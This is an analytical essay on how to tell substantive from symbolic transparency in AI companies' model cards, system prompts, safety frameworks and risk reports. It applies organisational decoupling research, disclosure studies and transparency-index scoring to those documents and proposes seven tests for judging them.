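# Telling substantive from symbolic transparency in AI company disclosures

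## What AI companies publish and what ceremonial compliance means

AI companies publish documents on new models, some of the instructions that steer their chatbots, written safety policies and, more recently, estimates of how dangerous their models are. Much of this began voluntarily, but California has required some of it by law since January 2026. Regulators, business customers, researchers and journalists rely on these documents because they have few other ways to learn what happens inside the companies.

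A disclosure is *substantive* if it changes what the company does, or if it lets outsiders make the company change. It is *symbolic* if it earns approval without changing the company's conduct. Sociologists call that approval legitimacy, the perception among outsiders that an organization is acting properly. Legitimacy helps attract customers, investment and staff, and it can keep regulators away, so organizations have a reason to publish policies even if the policies change nothing. Researchers have studied this behavior in schools, hospitals and employers since the 1970s. Ceremonial compliance is one name for adopting the form that outsiders expect while daily work goes on much as before.

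Judging a disclosure means asking separately whether the company disclosed something, whether the disclosure changed what the company did, and whether that change reduced any risk. A company can publish fully without changing what it does, or change a great deal without reducing risk.

### The four kinds of document

A model card is a document in which a developer describes a model's uses, test results, risks and safeguards. Researchers proposed the format in 2018, according to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), and model makers are still its main users. A system card also covers the product built around the model. Meta argued for this wider scope, saying that risk arises where data, model and product meet. For example, the same language model might power a homework helper with strict filters and an assistant that can send email. A card for the model alone would cover neither the filters nor the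 email access.

Model cards vary widely in content. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. More than 90 percent gave the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs, but over 80 percent had nothing on interpretability, meaning how far anyone can explain why the model produces its outputs. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counted safety and governance terms in the cards of models that anyone can download and run. Cards from Meta and Google used these terms more densely than cards for the Chinese Qwen models, while a model's number of downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation. Counting words is a crude measure, since a developer can mention a danger without reporting a test for it. Still, if developers wrote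 cards mainly to serve readers, the most popular models would probably have the fullest ones, so each developer's usual practice looks like a better explanation for the differences.

A system prompt is the instructions an operator gives a chatbot before the user's first message. It may set a tone, rule out topics or tell the chatbot which sources to trust. Unlike a model card, it is a working part of the product. Sarkar and Faik (2026), in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics*, class system prompts among the inputs that shape which values an AI system reproduces, and treat model cards as documentation. If the published prompt is the one in use, it shows readers part of the company's conduct. But the operator can replace the text at any time, and readers have to trust that their copy is current and complete. The prompt also doesn't show who chose the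 wording or why. Sarkar and Faik criticize existing transparency schemes for covering models, data and procedures but leaving out the organizational decisions behind them.

A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It usually centers on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stated safeguards. A company might commit to protecting a model better against theft once it can give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Frameworks change often. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in July 2026, less than three years after version 1.0. The policy now has chapters on industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap of safety goals, risk reports and internal governance.

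A risk report is a company's published argument about how much risk its models, taken together, pose at a given date. A card covers only one release. Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. In April 2026, Anthropic authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, to request outside review of these reports and to approve the reviewers.

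| Document | Who writes it | When it appears | Who reads it | What decision it could affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model or system card | The developer's research and safety staff | At a model's release, sometimes later | Businesses building on the model, researchers, regulators | Whether to release the model; whether and how to use it |
| System prompt | Staff of the company operating the chatbot | Whenever the operator chooses to post it | Users, researchers, journalists | Which instructions the operator keeps; how far users trust the answers |
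| Safety framework | Safety and policy staff, with approval from the leadership | Ideally before the dangerous capability exists, then in revisions | Regulators, researchers, employees, rival companies | Whether to continue training, add safeguards or hold a model back |
| Risk report | Safety staff, sometimes with outside reviewers | At intervals | The board, outside reviewers, regulators | Whether present safeguards are enough |

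Timing limits what each document can do. A card finished on launch day comes too late to affect the launch, unless staff ran the tests earlier and someone with authority read the results. It can still affect what customers and regulators do afterwards. A framework is more likely to affect a release because the company writes it before knowing which model will make its commitments hard to keep, though the company can also rewrite it before then.

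### Formal structure as ceremony

According to textbook theory in the 1970s, organizations had departments, job titles and written rules because these coordinated complicated work. But field researchers kept finding that staff broke rules, managers left decisions unimplemented, and inspections were too vague to coordinate anything. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, set out to explain why formal structure spreads anyway.

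Meyer and Rowan argued that much of an organization's formal structure comes from outside it. Law, professional training and public opinion determine what a proper hospital or firm looks like, and an organization without the expected parts looks negligent. Meyer and Rowan called these shared expectations "myths" because people take them for granted without checking results. For example, a building's owner needs No Smoking signs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces the rule. A firm gains from employing economists even if nobody reads or believes their analyses, because investors find a plan that includes econometrics more credible. If the plan fails, the managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure. An organization that adopts the expected structures gains legitimacy, and with it resources and a better chance of survival, however well or badly it works.

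Organizations are expected to adopt general structures that may not fit their particular work. A standard curriculum, for example, may suit none of the students in a class. An organization that checked its work closely against its formal rules would create a public record of its own inconsistencies, so it loosens the connection between the two, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers delegate the work to professionals and give them little supervision. They describe goals as activities rather than results (hospitals treat patients, and say less about how many they cure). They also avoid collecting awkward data and turn inspection into a ritual. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government bodies often cooperate by accepting credentials and stated goals at face value, since relationships based on formal categories are more stable than those based on inspection.

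Decoupling of policy from practice is most likely where outputs are hard to appraise. Meyer and Rowan observed that customers and governments can inspect a car, but legal action cannot so easily discredit a high school graduate. By that reasoning, AI companies are likely to keep policy and practice closer together on performance than on safety. A customer soon finds out whether a chatbot writes working code, but finding out whether it would help a determined person make a weapon takes expertise, money and access. This is an inference from a theory whose six propositions Meyer and Rowan illustrated but did not test.

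Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, applied the argument to a case where the outside expectation was a statute. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin, but did not clearly define discrimination. In a 1992 article, summarized in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* (2024), she identified three features of a law that leave organizations to decide what compliance means: ambiguous wording, a focus on procedures, and weak enforcement. Employers responded to the Act with visible changes, such as new offices and positions. When one employer's arrangement survived a legal challenge, or was never challenged, others copied it.

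In 1999 Edelman and two co-authors studied one such arrangement, the internal grievance procedure. Employers saw it as protection against liability, regardless of how well it reduced discrimination. Courts could come to accept it as evidence of reasonable effort, though some refused and held the employer liable anyway. Where judges accepted it, employers had in effect helped write the standard they were judged by. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the organizations subject to a law partly shape what it means.

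Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the part of the argument about courts on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly inferred that an employer had not discriminated from the mere presence of structures such as antiharassment policies. They deferred most when plaintiffs had little power and when the legal theory depended on unobservable attributes of the organization. *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, an analysis of opinions from the same decades, links this uncritical deference to an advantage for employers. Both studies are better evidence about judges than about workplaces, because court opinions cover only the disputes that reached that stage.

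AI law could take the same course. Nobody has settled how to measure catastrophic risk from a model. Companies wrote most of the existing safety documents, so a judge or regulator who needs to know what a reasonable safety framework contains will find few examples besides theirs.

### Two gaps: policy from practice, means from ends

Meyer and Rowan wrote mainly about organizations that do not follow their own formal rules. Bromley and Powell (2012) reviewed the research that followed in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* and argued that this focus had hidden a more common and more consequential problem. Under growing pressure to be accountable, organizations increasingly carry out their policies, but the policies fail to achieve their purpose.

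Policy–practice decoupling is a gap between an organization's formal policy and what it does. Suppose an AI company commits to testing, before release, whether each new model could help someone develop biological weapons. A rival launches early, and the company releases its own model before finishing the tests. An outsider who obtained the dates of the tests and the release could prove the breach.

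Means–ends decoupling occurs when an organization carries out a policy that does not achieve its purpose. Suppose the same company runs every promised test on time, but the tests are multiple-choice questions about biology. The model scores below the threshold, so the company releases it. Over a long conversation, a user with some laboratory training then gets practical help of a kind the tests did not measure. The company has broken no commitment, but its policy has not reduced the risk.

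This sort of failure is common where people cannot easily see what an organization does, trace effects to causes or measure results, and AI safety has all of these difficulties. Bromley and Powell list the consequences of trying to monitor work under such conditions: internal structures grow more complex, reform never ends, and resources often drift away from core goals. A company with a growing safety department, frequent policy revisions and a steady output of reports may be taking the problem seriously or may be showing these symptoms, and the number of safety documents it publishes does not show which.

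Policy–practice decoupling occurs when a company's conduct doesn't match its disclosures, and means–ends decoupling when its conduct doesn't affect risk. A disclosure can therefore be substantive, in that it changed what the company did, and still leave people no safer. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) similarly argues that researchers of corporate social responsibility have to study not only whether companies carry out their programs but also how those programs affect the environment and society.

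### Symbolic does not mean dishonest

Calling a disclosure symbolic describes its effect and is not an accusation. Meyer and Rowan stated explicitly that the confidence and good faith produced by ceremony are "in no way fraudulent", and that ceremony may be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts when formal rules and practical demands conflict. They took no position on whether loosely coupled organizations are bad for society overall.

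Later fieldwork supports separating effect from motive. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where a firm's response arose locally, without firm-wide coordination, the gap between policy and practice could be intentional or unplanned. An AI company could develop such a gap without anyone deciding to ignore the policy if a policy team writes a framework in good faith, a product team works to a launch date, and each assumes that the other has checked with the security team.

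An accurate document is not necessarily binding. A developer may report every test result correctly in a model card but have settled on the release weeks before the tests began, so that the card had no part in the decision. A company may also say openly that a document does not bind it. Anthropic calls the goals in its safety roadmap "no hard commitments", as GovAI notes, while accepting that missing them would reflect poorly on the company. Readers can overestimate how much a document constrains a company even when nobody misleads them on purpose. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a leader of the revision of Anthropic's framework conceded that people had easily taken the framework for a promise to pause unilaterally, and held the company responsible for that impression.

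An accurate document that does not bind the company can still become substantive if readers act on it. A customer may refuse to buy because of a poor test result in a card, or a legislator may quote a risk report when drafting a bill. Such readers need both an interest in the matter and some power over the company.

### The unseen alternative

Calling a disclosure substantive means claiming that publishing it changed what the company did. Outsiders can read the document and observe some of the company's conduct, but they cannot observe what the company would have done if it had never published the document.

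One of Anthropic's roadmap goals was to launch ambitious research projects on security, and in April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had launched them. We can't tell from this match whether publishing the goal led to the projects. It may have helped them get funding over competing priorities, or the company may have already planned them and written down what it expected to do. A third factor, such as a security team with influence over the leadership, may have produced both the goal and the projects.

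A mismatch between what a company promised and what it did is not much easier to interpret than a match. A company that carries out half of a promised testing program has broken its word, but it may still have done far more testing than it would have without the promise. A breach shows that the document failed to constrain the company at that point, but doesn't rule out that it had some influence. The strongest effects may leave no public trace, as when staff cite a framework in a meeting and the company drops a model that nobody outside had heard of.

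Researchers usually test whether a policy changes behavior by comparing many organizations, some with the policy and some without. Edelman and her colleagues had more than a thousand court opinions to study. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, and they adopted similar documents within a few years of one another, under similar pressures, so there is almost no group without such documents to compare them with. Insiders know more, but they have reasons to believe that their policies matter, and even they may not be able to tell what would have happened without them. It is easiest to infer what a company would have done without a policy when the policy requires one thing and the company's commercial interest plainly favors another.

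## Features that predicted follow-through in other industries

In older industries, researchers can use public records to compare what hundreds of companies did after announcing the same kind of policy. Their results suggest which features of a promise, and of the company making it, are associated with follow-through. Most of these studies measured features of companies rather than of documents, so applying the results to model cards and safety frameworks requires some inference.

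### Pay plans and share buybacks

From the 1970s, large US companies under pressure from shareholders adopted long-term incentive plans, which pay top executives in shares or cash only if the company meets set goals over several years. Executives had reason to dislike the plans, which put their pay at risk. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, followed 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades and found that many adopted a plan and then used it little or not at all, with no grants made under 54 percent of the plans. Unused plans were more common at companies with powerful chief executives and at companies that had performed badly. Early adopters were more likely to put their plans into effect, while later ones seemed to want the legitimacy of having a plan, so adopting a practice is weaker evidence about a company once the practice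 has become standard.

*The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998), which used ten years of data on over 400 corporations, found that share prices rose when a company adopted a plan, even if the company never used it. Adopting a plan on paper also made other reforms less likely, including ones that would have weakened the chief executive's control over the board. Approval, even from people with money at stake, is therefore poor evidence of follow-through.

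Westphal and Zajac then studied share buybacks in *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001). In a buyback, the board authorizes the company to buy its own shares, which returns cash to shareholders and leaves managers less to spend as they like. The 412 large and medium-sized US companies in the study adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years. A plan typically gave the number of shares, the reason for buying them and the source of the money, but no date, so a company that had bought nothing could always say it had not done so yet.

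Westphal and Zajac measured follow-through in each of the five years after a company adopted a buyback plan by dividing the shares it bought that year by the shares still available under the plan. The average was 9 percent a year, so total completion was higher. Companies that adopt buyback plans may differ from those that don't, so the researchers first modeled which companies adopted a plan, then modeled how much those companies bought, correcting for that difference. They measured the chief executive's power with an index of four things: length of service compared with the directors', the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took over, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned.

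Companies with more powerful chief executives bought back slightly less stock. An increase of one standard deviation in power went with about 0.4 percentage points less per year, against that average of 9. Companies also bought back less if their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had left buybacks unfinished, or if they had earlier left a pay plan unused. Both effects were stronger under powerful chief executives. More surprisingly, companies with more stock held by pension funds, banks and other institutions carried out less of their plans. Westphal and Zajac suggest that these investors find it hard to sell large holdings and care about the formal signs of good governance, which may make them easier to satisfy with a symbolic plan.

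Finance researchers have been more charitable. David Ikenberry, a finance professor at the University of Illinois, said in *Study: Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009) that phantom programs exist but are rare, and that most buybacks have sound economic motives and pay off for investors. A company may also leave a buyback unfinished for an innocent reason, such as a lawsuit or a price war that used up the cash. Westphal and Zajac accepted this but replied that such random events would not correlate with the chief executive's power. The two positions are compatible, since a symbolic plan need not be dishonest. Baker, Veit and Powell point out in *Stock Repurchases And False Signals* that it is illegal for a company to deliberately announce a larger buyback than it expects to make, though the likely rise in its share price gives it a reason to do so.

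### Pollution and the role of enforcement

In the chemical industry, researchers have tested whether a program changed outcomes as well as conduct. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's US trade association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a set of codes on safety, pollution and relations with local communities. For its first decade, the program had no outside audits or explicit penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic chemical emissions that plants must report to the federal government. They found no evidence that the program sped up its members' improvement, and members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than nonmembers. One explanation is free riding, in which a company benefits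 from the program's reputation without spending anything on cleaner plants. The study can't show whether penalties would have fixed this, because there was no version of the program with penalties to compare.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some facilities had committed to regulating themselves by auditing their own operations and reporting violations to the Environmental Protection Agency. These facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had a poor compliance record or had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions.

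Close inspection helped follow-through while explicit threats hurt it, plausibly because a facility facing punishment will promise almost anything to satisfy the regulator, so its promise is weak evidence of what it intends. Inspection continues after the promise and makes it harder to forget. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but can't replace it. These findings suggest giving less weight to commitments that AI companies make during a scandal or just before a vote on a bill.

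A company can also mislead by choosing what to report. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou (2016) examined 4,750 public companies headquartered in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. They compared the share of relevant environmental indicators each company disclosed with the same share weighted by the damage each indicator represented. Suppose a company reports eight of ten indicators, but those eight cover only 30 percent of its environmental damage. The gap between 80 percent and 30 percent, 50 points, measures how selective it has been. A rival that reports only three indicators covering 90 percent of its damage would score lower by count but disclose far more of the damage it does.

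Marquis and his co-authors found that companies that did more environmental damage disclosed less selectively, particularly in countries where they were more exposed to scrutiny and global norms. This again suggests that outside attention discourages selective disclosure. Selective disclosure is also a reason not to judge a model card by the number of tests in it, since a card with forty results can leave out the one that would worry a regulator.

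### Promises that bind later, and practices without promises

All of these studies measure the gap between policy and practice over a fixed period. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) followed such a gap for longer, in a government agency in a post-communist country. Under outside pressure, the agency adopted a formal, rule-based procedure for allocating its budget, while senior officials went on dividing the money by their own judgment. To keep up the formal procedure, they needed staff who understood it, and the people they hired believed in it. As these newcomers grew in number and older officials left, the agency began to allocate money as the policy said it should. Calling the policy symbolic would have been accurate in the early years but not later. Because this was a single agency, the case shows that a symbolic policy can turn into practice, but not how often that happens.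 Something similar could happen at an AI company that hires safety researchers to write a framework for show.

Companies often describe ideals of social responsibility that they don't yet meet, which critics call hypocrisy. In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argue on theoretical grounds that such talk can change a company, because employees and outsiders can quote it back to managers and demand that they live up to it. They also argue that companies would aim lower if they could announce only what they already did.

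The unused pay plans are a counterexample, because announcing them reduced the pressure for further reform. Whether a public statement pushes a company to act or helps it avoid acting probably depends on the audience. Staff who can quit, or a board that can dismiss the chief executive, may hold the company to an aspiration, while an audience that only wants reassurance will stop asking. One sign that a statement is binding is that people later cite it against the company and the company gives way.

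Some organizations keep up a practice but avoid adopting a formal policy on it. Desai (2026), in *Decoupling in a Different Way*, argues that this happens where outsiders can see the practice, because a formal policy would raise expectations and make the practice harder to drop. Desai tested this on a nationwide panel of police agencies and their community policing policies. Agencies that used community policing more were more likely to have a formal policy on it, but the link was weaker where they faced competing outside pressures. Desai found no evidence that powerful stakeholders could push agencies to adopt such policies faster as the practice spread.

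Police agencies are very different from AI companies, but the incentive is similar. A developer might run the same safety test on every model without ever promising to run it on the next one. Outsiders who looked only at its policies would underestimate how much testing it does, though they would be right that nothing stops it from quietly dropping the test.

### Three gaps in AI data disclosure

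*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies research on disclosure to laws that require AI developers to describe their training data. Its main examples are California's AB 2013 (a 2024 statute on generative AI) and the European Union's AI Act. It identifies three gaps, any of which can leave such a law with little effect.

The specification gap is the difference between the goal of a disclosure and the information it contains. AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their datasets include copyrighted material. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained on her book learns almost nothing from a "yes". She needs a way to ask about that book. Shen and colleagues call this membership access, and they found no current policy that requires it.

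The enforcement gap is the difference between what the rules require and what anyone enforces. Advocates of AI transparency often cite US nutrition labels as a model, so Shen and colleagues looked at how well regulators enforce the labeling rules. In random samples in 1994, the Food and Drug Administration found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The two federal agencies responsible for food labels nonetheless stopped random checks, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. California's AB 2013 may be enforced just as weakly. It doesn't name an agency to enforce it, and the likeliest route, the state's Unfair Competition Law, carries civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. In the EU, a developer that breaks certain transparency rules can be fined 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. A full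 account of training data could also help copyright holders sue, so a developer in California might rationally disclose too little and risk the smaller penalty.

The impact gap is the gap between disclosing information and changing developers' practices or public understanding. To close it, readers have to understand the disclosure and have an alternative to the company's product, and their pressure has to move the company in the intended direction. If every good model has learned from the same scraped web pages, an unhappy customer has no better alternative. Pressure can also have perverse effects. When US food makers had to disclose sesame as an allergen, they reported it as an ingredient more often, because they were less likely to be penalized for reporting too much than too little. AI developers could respond to a data law by listing thousands of sources in no useful order, or by relabeling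 a sensitive dataset while continuing to use it.

Shen and colleagues analyze laws and do not measure how companies have behaved, but their distinctions help explain why a disclosure fails. It can contain the wrong information, nobody may be able to make the company tell the truth, or the information can be true and relevant but change nothing.

### The seven tests

The tests below turn these findings into questions that a reader can ask about a published document.

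| Test | A disclosure passes if |
|---|---|
| Specific | a reader could describe an event that would break it |
| Timely | the company published it before making the decision it concerns |
| Tied to a consequence | it states what the company will do if a given result or breach occurs |
| Checkable | outsiders can find out whether it is true, or whether the company kept to it |
| Visibly revised | the company announces changes, explains them and keeps old versions available |
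| Enforceable | someone other than the managers who made it can compel the company to comply or penalize it |
| Costly | it makes the company give up money, time or reputation, including by admitting facts against its interest |

The buyback plans show why a disclosure must be specific enough for readers to tell whether the company has broken its commitment. The plans gave an exact number of shares but no deadline, so no failure to buy could clearly count as a breach. A disclosure can therefore give exact figures and still be vague about what matters. An AI company could appear specific by promising to run at least 200 safety tests without saying what result would stop a release.

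The case for timing as a predictor of follow-through rests more on logic than on measurement, because none of the studies above compared early disclosures with late ones. A model card finished on launch day cannot have influenced the launch, and the argument that aspirational talk can lead to action also depends on the talk coming first. A company could technically pass a timing test by publishing its policy after its managers have privately decided but before they announce the decision, or by setting a threshold that it already knows its next model won't reach.

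The main reason to ask for a stated consequence is that Responsible Care members faced no explicit penalty for ignoring the program's codes and improved no faster than other companies, although other features of the program may also explain this. For a safety framework, the consequence might be holding back a model or adding a named safeguard. A promise to "convene a review" or consider further measures is cosmetic because it places no real burden on the company.

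Several findings suggest that disclosures should be checkable. Facilities under closer inspection kept more of their commitments, companies under more scrutiny disclosed less selectively, and food makers misstated vitamins on labels that few people tested. The US Securities and Exchange Commission seems to have drawn the same lesson about buybacks, responding to suspected abuses with a new disclosure rule. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open-Market Stock Repurchases* (2007) treats that rule as a test case for retroactive disclosure more generally. But someone also has to check the disclosures. Investors in the 1980s could have looked up whether companies used their pay plans, but share prices suggest that few investors did. A company can also appear open to checking by publishing large amounts of raw data on harmless matters or by giving a friendly reviewer access to a version of the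 model that customers never use.

Visible revision has the least support because none of these studies measured it, though two suggest why it should matter. The agency Tilcsik studied shows that a policy's force can change while its wording stays the same, so readers have to follow a policy over time. Desai's account implies that organizations value being able to drop a practice without anyone objecting, and a public record of changes makes that harder. A company could meet this standard superficially by publishing a long change log that records every punctuation fix but describes a weakened commitment as a clarification.

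A company is more likely to keep a promise if someone else can enforce it. Companies whose boards were more independent of the chief executive carried out more of their announced buybacks. Shen and colleagues add that a law needs a primary enforcement agency with enough resources, and penalties in proportion to the violation. Management can imitate enforcement by setting up an oversight body and choosing its members. In the buyback study, directors who had joined after the chief executive counted as a sign of the chief executive's power.

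Sacrifices are worth looking for because, in the economics of signaling, an action helps separate sincere companies from insincere ones if the insincere ones would lose too much by copying it. Executives lost nothing when their company adopted a pay plan, but awards made under it in place of fixed salary put their income at risk. Admissions against interest work in a similar way, because a company has little reason to invent a fact that will drive customers away. But a company can appear to make a sacrifice without losing anything. It may credit its safety policy for a delay that a software fault had already made unavoidable, or admit that its model is dangerously capable, which also advertises the model's capability to customers.

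Several of the best predictors in these studies are not in the table because they describe the company rather than the document: a dominant chief executive, a record of broken commitments, and late adoption of practices that other companies already have. Before opening the document, a reader can use them to form an initial estimate of how likely the company is to mean what it publishes.

### A worked example with invented numbers

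Bayes' rule combines a starting estimate with evidence. It multiplies the starting odds that a disclosure is substantive by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the disclosure is substantive divided by the probability of seeing it if the disclosure is symbolic. Evidence with a ratio near 1 barely helps tell the two apart.

Suppose an AI company publishes a very long safety report and later delays a profitable release, saying its policy required the delay. The probabilities below are invented.

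| Evidence | Probability if substantive | Probability if symbolic | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very long report | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 |
| Costly delay required by the policy | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Both, if independent | 0.24 | 0.03 | 8 |

If the starting odds are even, the two pieces of evidence together give odds of 8 to 1 that the disclosure is substantive, or a probability of about 89 percent. Most of this comes from the delay, which alone would give odds of 6 to 1. The long report alone would give only 4 to 3, because most companies with symbolic policies also publish long reports. The probability of 0.05 allows for the possibility that a company would have delayed anyway and credited its policy.

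The final odds depend heavily on how often companies with symbolic policies claim such delays, and also on the starting odds. If the rate were 15 percent instead of 5, the ratio for the delay would fall from 6 to 2 and the final odds to less than 3 to 1. For a company with a history of broken commitments, a reader might begin at 1 to 4, and the evidence would then raise the odds only to 2 to 1, even at the 5 percent rate.

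The absence of a delay is much weaker evidence than a delay. In this example, a company with a substantive policy has a 70 percent chance of not delaying, perhaps because its model never came close to a threshold, compared with 95 percent for a company with a symbolic policy. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.74. Combined with the long report, this leaves the odds almost exactly even, so outsiders still have little basis for judging a policy that has never required a major sacrifice.

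Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the features are independent within each group, meaning that among substantive disclosures, and separately among symbolic ones, seeing one feature doesn't make another more or less likely. The seven tests don't meet this condition. Suppose 60 percent of substantive disclosures are specific, compared with 30 percent of symbolic ones, and the same percentages are checkable. Each feature has a ratio of 2, so a reader who treats them as independent will multiply the odds by 4. But if the two features always occur together, finding the second adds no information, and the correct ratio for the pair is 2.

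Features occur together for several reasons. A vague promise is hard for outsiders to check, and therefore hard for a court to enforce. A statute may require several features at once, so that even a reluctant company will show all of them. Companies also copy one another's documents, so one well-drafted template can make a whole industry look sincere. Other features conflict. For example, the prospect of enforcement may lead a company's lawyers to make its commitments vaguer. Counting the tests a company passes would therefore be misleading, because six passes from the same template may be weaker evidence than one decision that cost the company a month of sales.

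The probabilities also shift as companies learn what readers look for. A long report once took months of staff time, which gave a company with no interest in its own policy some reason not to write one. Now a language model can draft one in an afternoon. As more companies use one for this, the 0.6 in the table will rise toward 0.8, and a report's length will no longer help readers predict follow-through.

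## Scoring disclosure: the transparency index and the White House commitments

Several research groups have scored AI companies on their disclosures. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a company earns a point for each of up to 100 kinds of information it publishes about a model and the business around it. (A foundation model is a large model, like those behind ChatGPT, that can serve as the base for many products.) A second project scored how well companies could show they had kept promises made to the White House from 2023 onward, and a third graded the wording of safety frameworks. All three rely on documents that companies publish, so they measure disclosure much better than conduct, and none measures risk.

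### How the index works

Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities have published the index three times. Each indicator is a yes-or-no question with notes on what would count as an answer. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), has 34 questions about what goes into a model, 30 about the model and its release, and 36 about what happens once people use it. Examples include whether the company names its five largest sources of licensed training data and whether it names the outside parties that tested the model before release. Every question carries the same weight, so disclosing an organization chart adds as much to a company's score as disclosing an evaluation of the model's risks.

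Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven, including OpenAI and Google, wrote their own reports. The index team compiled reports from public documents for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Two team members scored each answer separately and agreed on 89 percent of them. The companies could then correct or add to their answers before the team finalized the scores.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) kept the original questions but asked companies to submit answers, whereas in 2023 the team had searched for the information itself. The three editions therefore differ in several ways.

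| Edition | Companies | Who gathered the answers | Questions | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Index team | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies | Same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; index team for six | 9 unchanged, 36 reworked, 55 new | 40.69 | 95 |

Companies disclose least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and how that use affects society. In 2025 they earned an average of 15 percent of the points for the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, and between 25 and 29 percent in the other three areas. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and competition from describing their computing power. IBM nevertheless earned every point on both. It may have had less to protect than its larger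 rivals, since it reported that its model cost about $10 million in total.

Companies also disclose selectively. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from capability tests, but only four earned the equivalent point for tests of risk. Good capability results help sell a model, and risk results could help someone sue. No company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and the tests it reported. A model trained on the test questions will score higher than it should, so readers can't be sure what the capability results mean either.

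### Did transparency decline?

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), written by members of the index team, presents the fall from 58 to about 40 as a loss of transparency but notes that the criteria changed. The new criteria were often stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point by clearly describing several capabilities, even in terms as broad as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Other criteria became easier to meet. For example, companies now had to name only their five largest data sources. Measuring how much of the fall came from the new criteria would require rescoring the 2024 answers against them.

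The set of companies changed too. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5 points, compared with about 49 for the nine companies also scored in 2024. Seven of those nine lost points, including Mistral, which lost 37, and Meta, which lost 29. IBM gained 31 points, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16. Wan and colleagues give exact changes for eight of the nine, and these average to a fall of about 6 points, compared with the headline fall of 17.

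Even some of those changes are hard to interpret. Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and reports by the index team score about half as much as reports by companies. Part of that gap exists because a company can reveal unpublished information in its own report, and part probably exists because secretive companies are less willing to write one. On six questions that the team could answer from public material alone, companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others averaged 3.5.

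The six companies in all three editions scored about 7 points higher on average in 2025 than in 2023, although Meta and OpenAI scored lower. The team found the 2023 answers by searching and probably missed some, which would make the average increase look larger than it was.

The best evidence of a decline comes from the questions that stayed the same. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 and withheld it in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the provider of its computing power. Meta still gave the type of chips it used, but no longer the number. Anyone could download Mistral's earlier flagship model, but only the company could run or license the later one. So some companies became less open, but the evidence doesn't support an industry-wide fall of 17 points.

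### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing models before release, protecting them from theft and marking AI-generated images. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included no penalties, and nobody was responsible for monitoring compliance. The July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company that stayed behind the leaders could say the commitments had never applied to it. The September version covered models more powerful than each company's own best model.

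In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. They scored all 16 companies using only documents that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company on each indicator and initially agreed 76 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments. A promise to "protect children", for example, could mean blocking abusive images or monitoring how young children use a chatbot.

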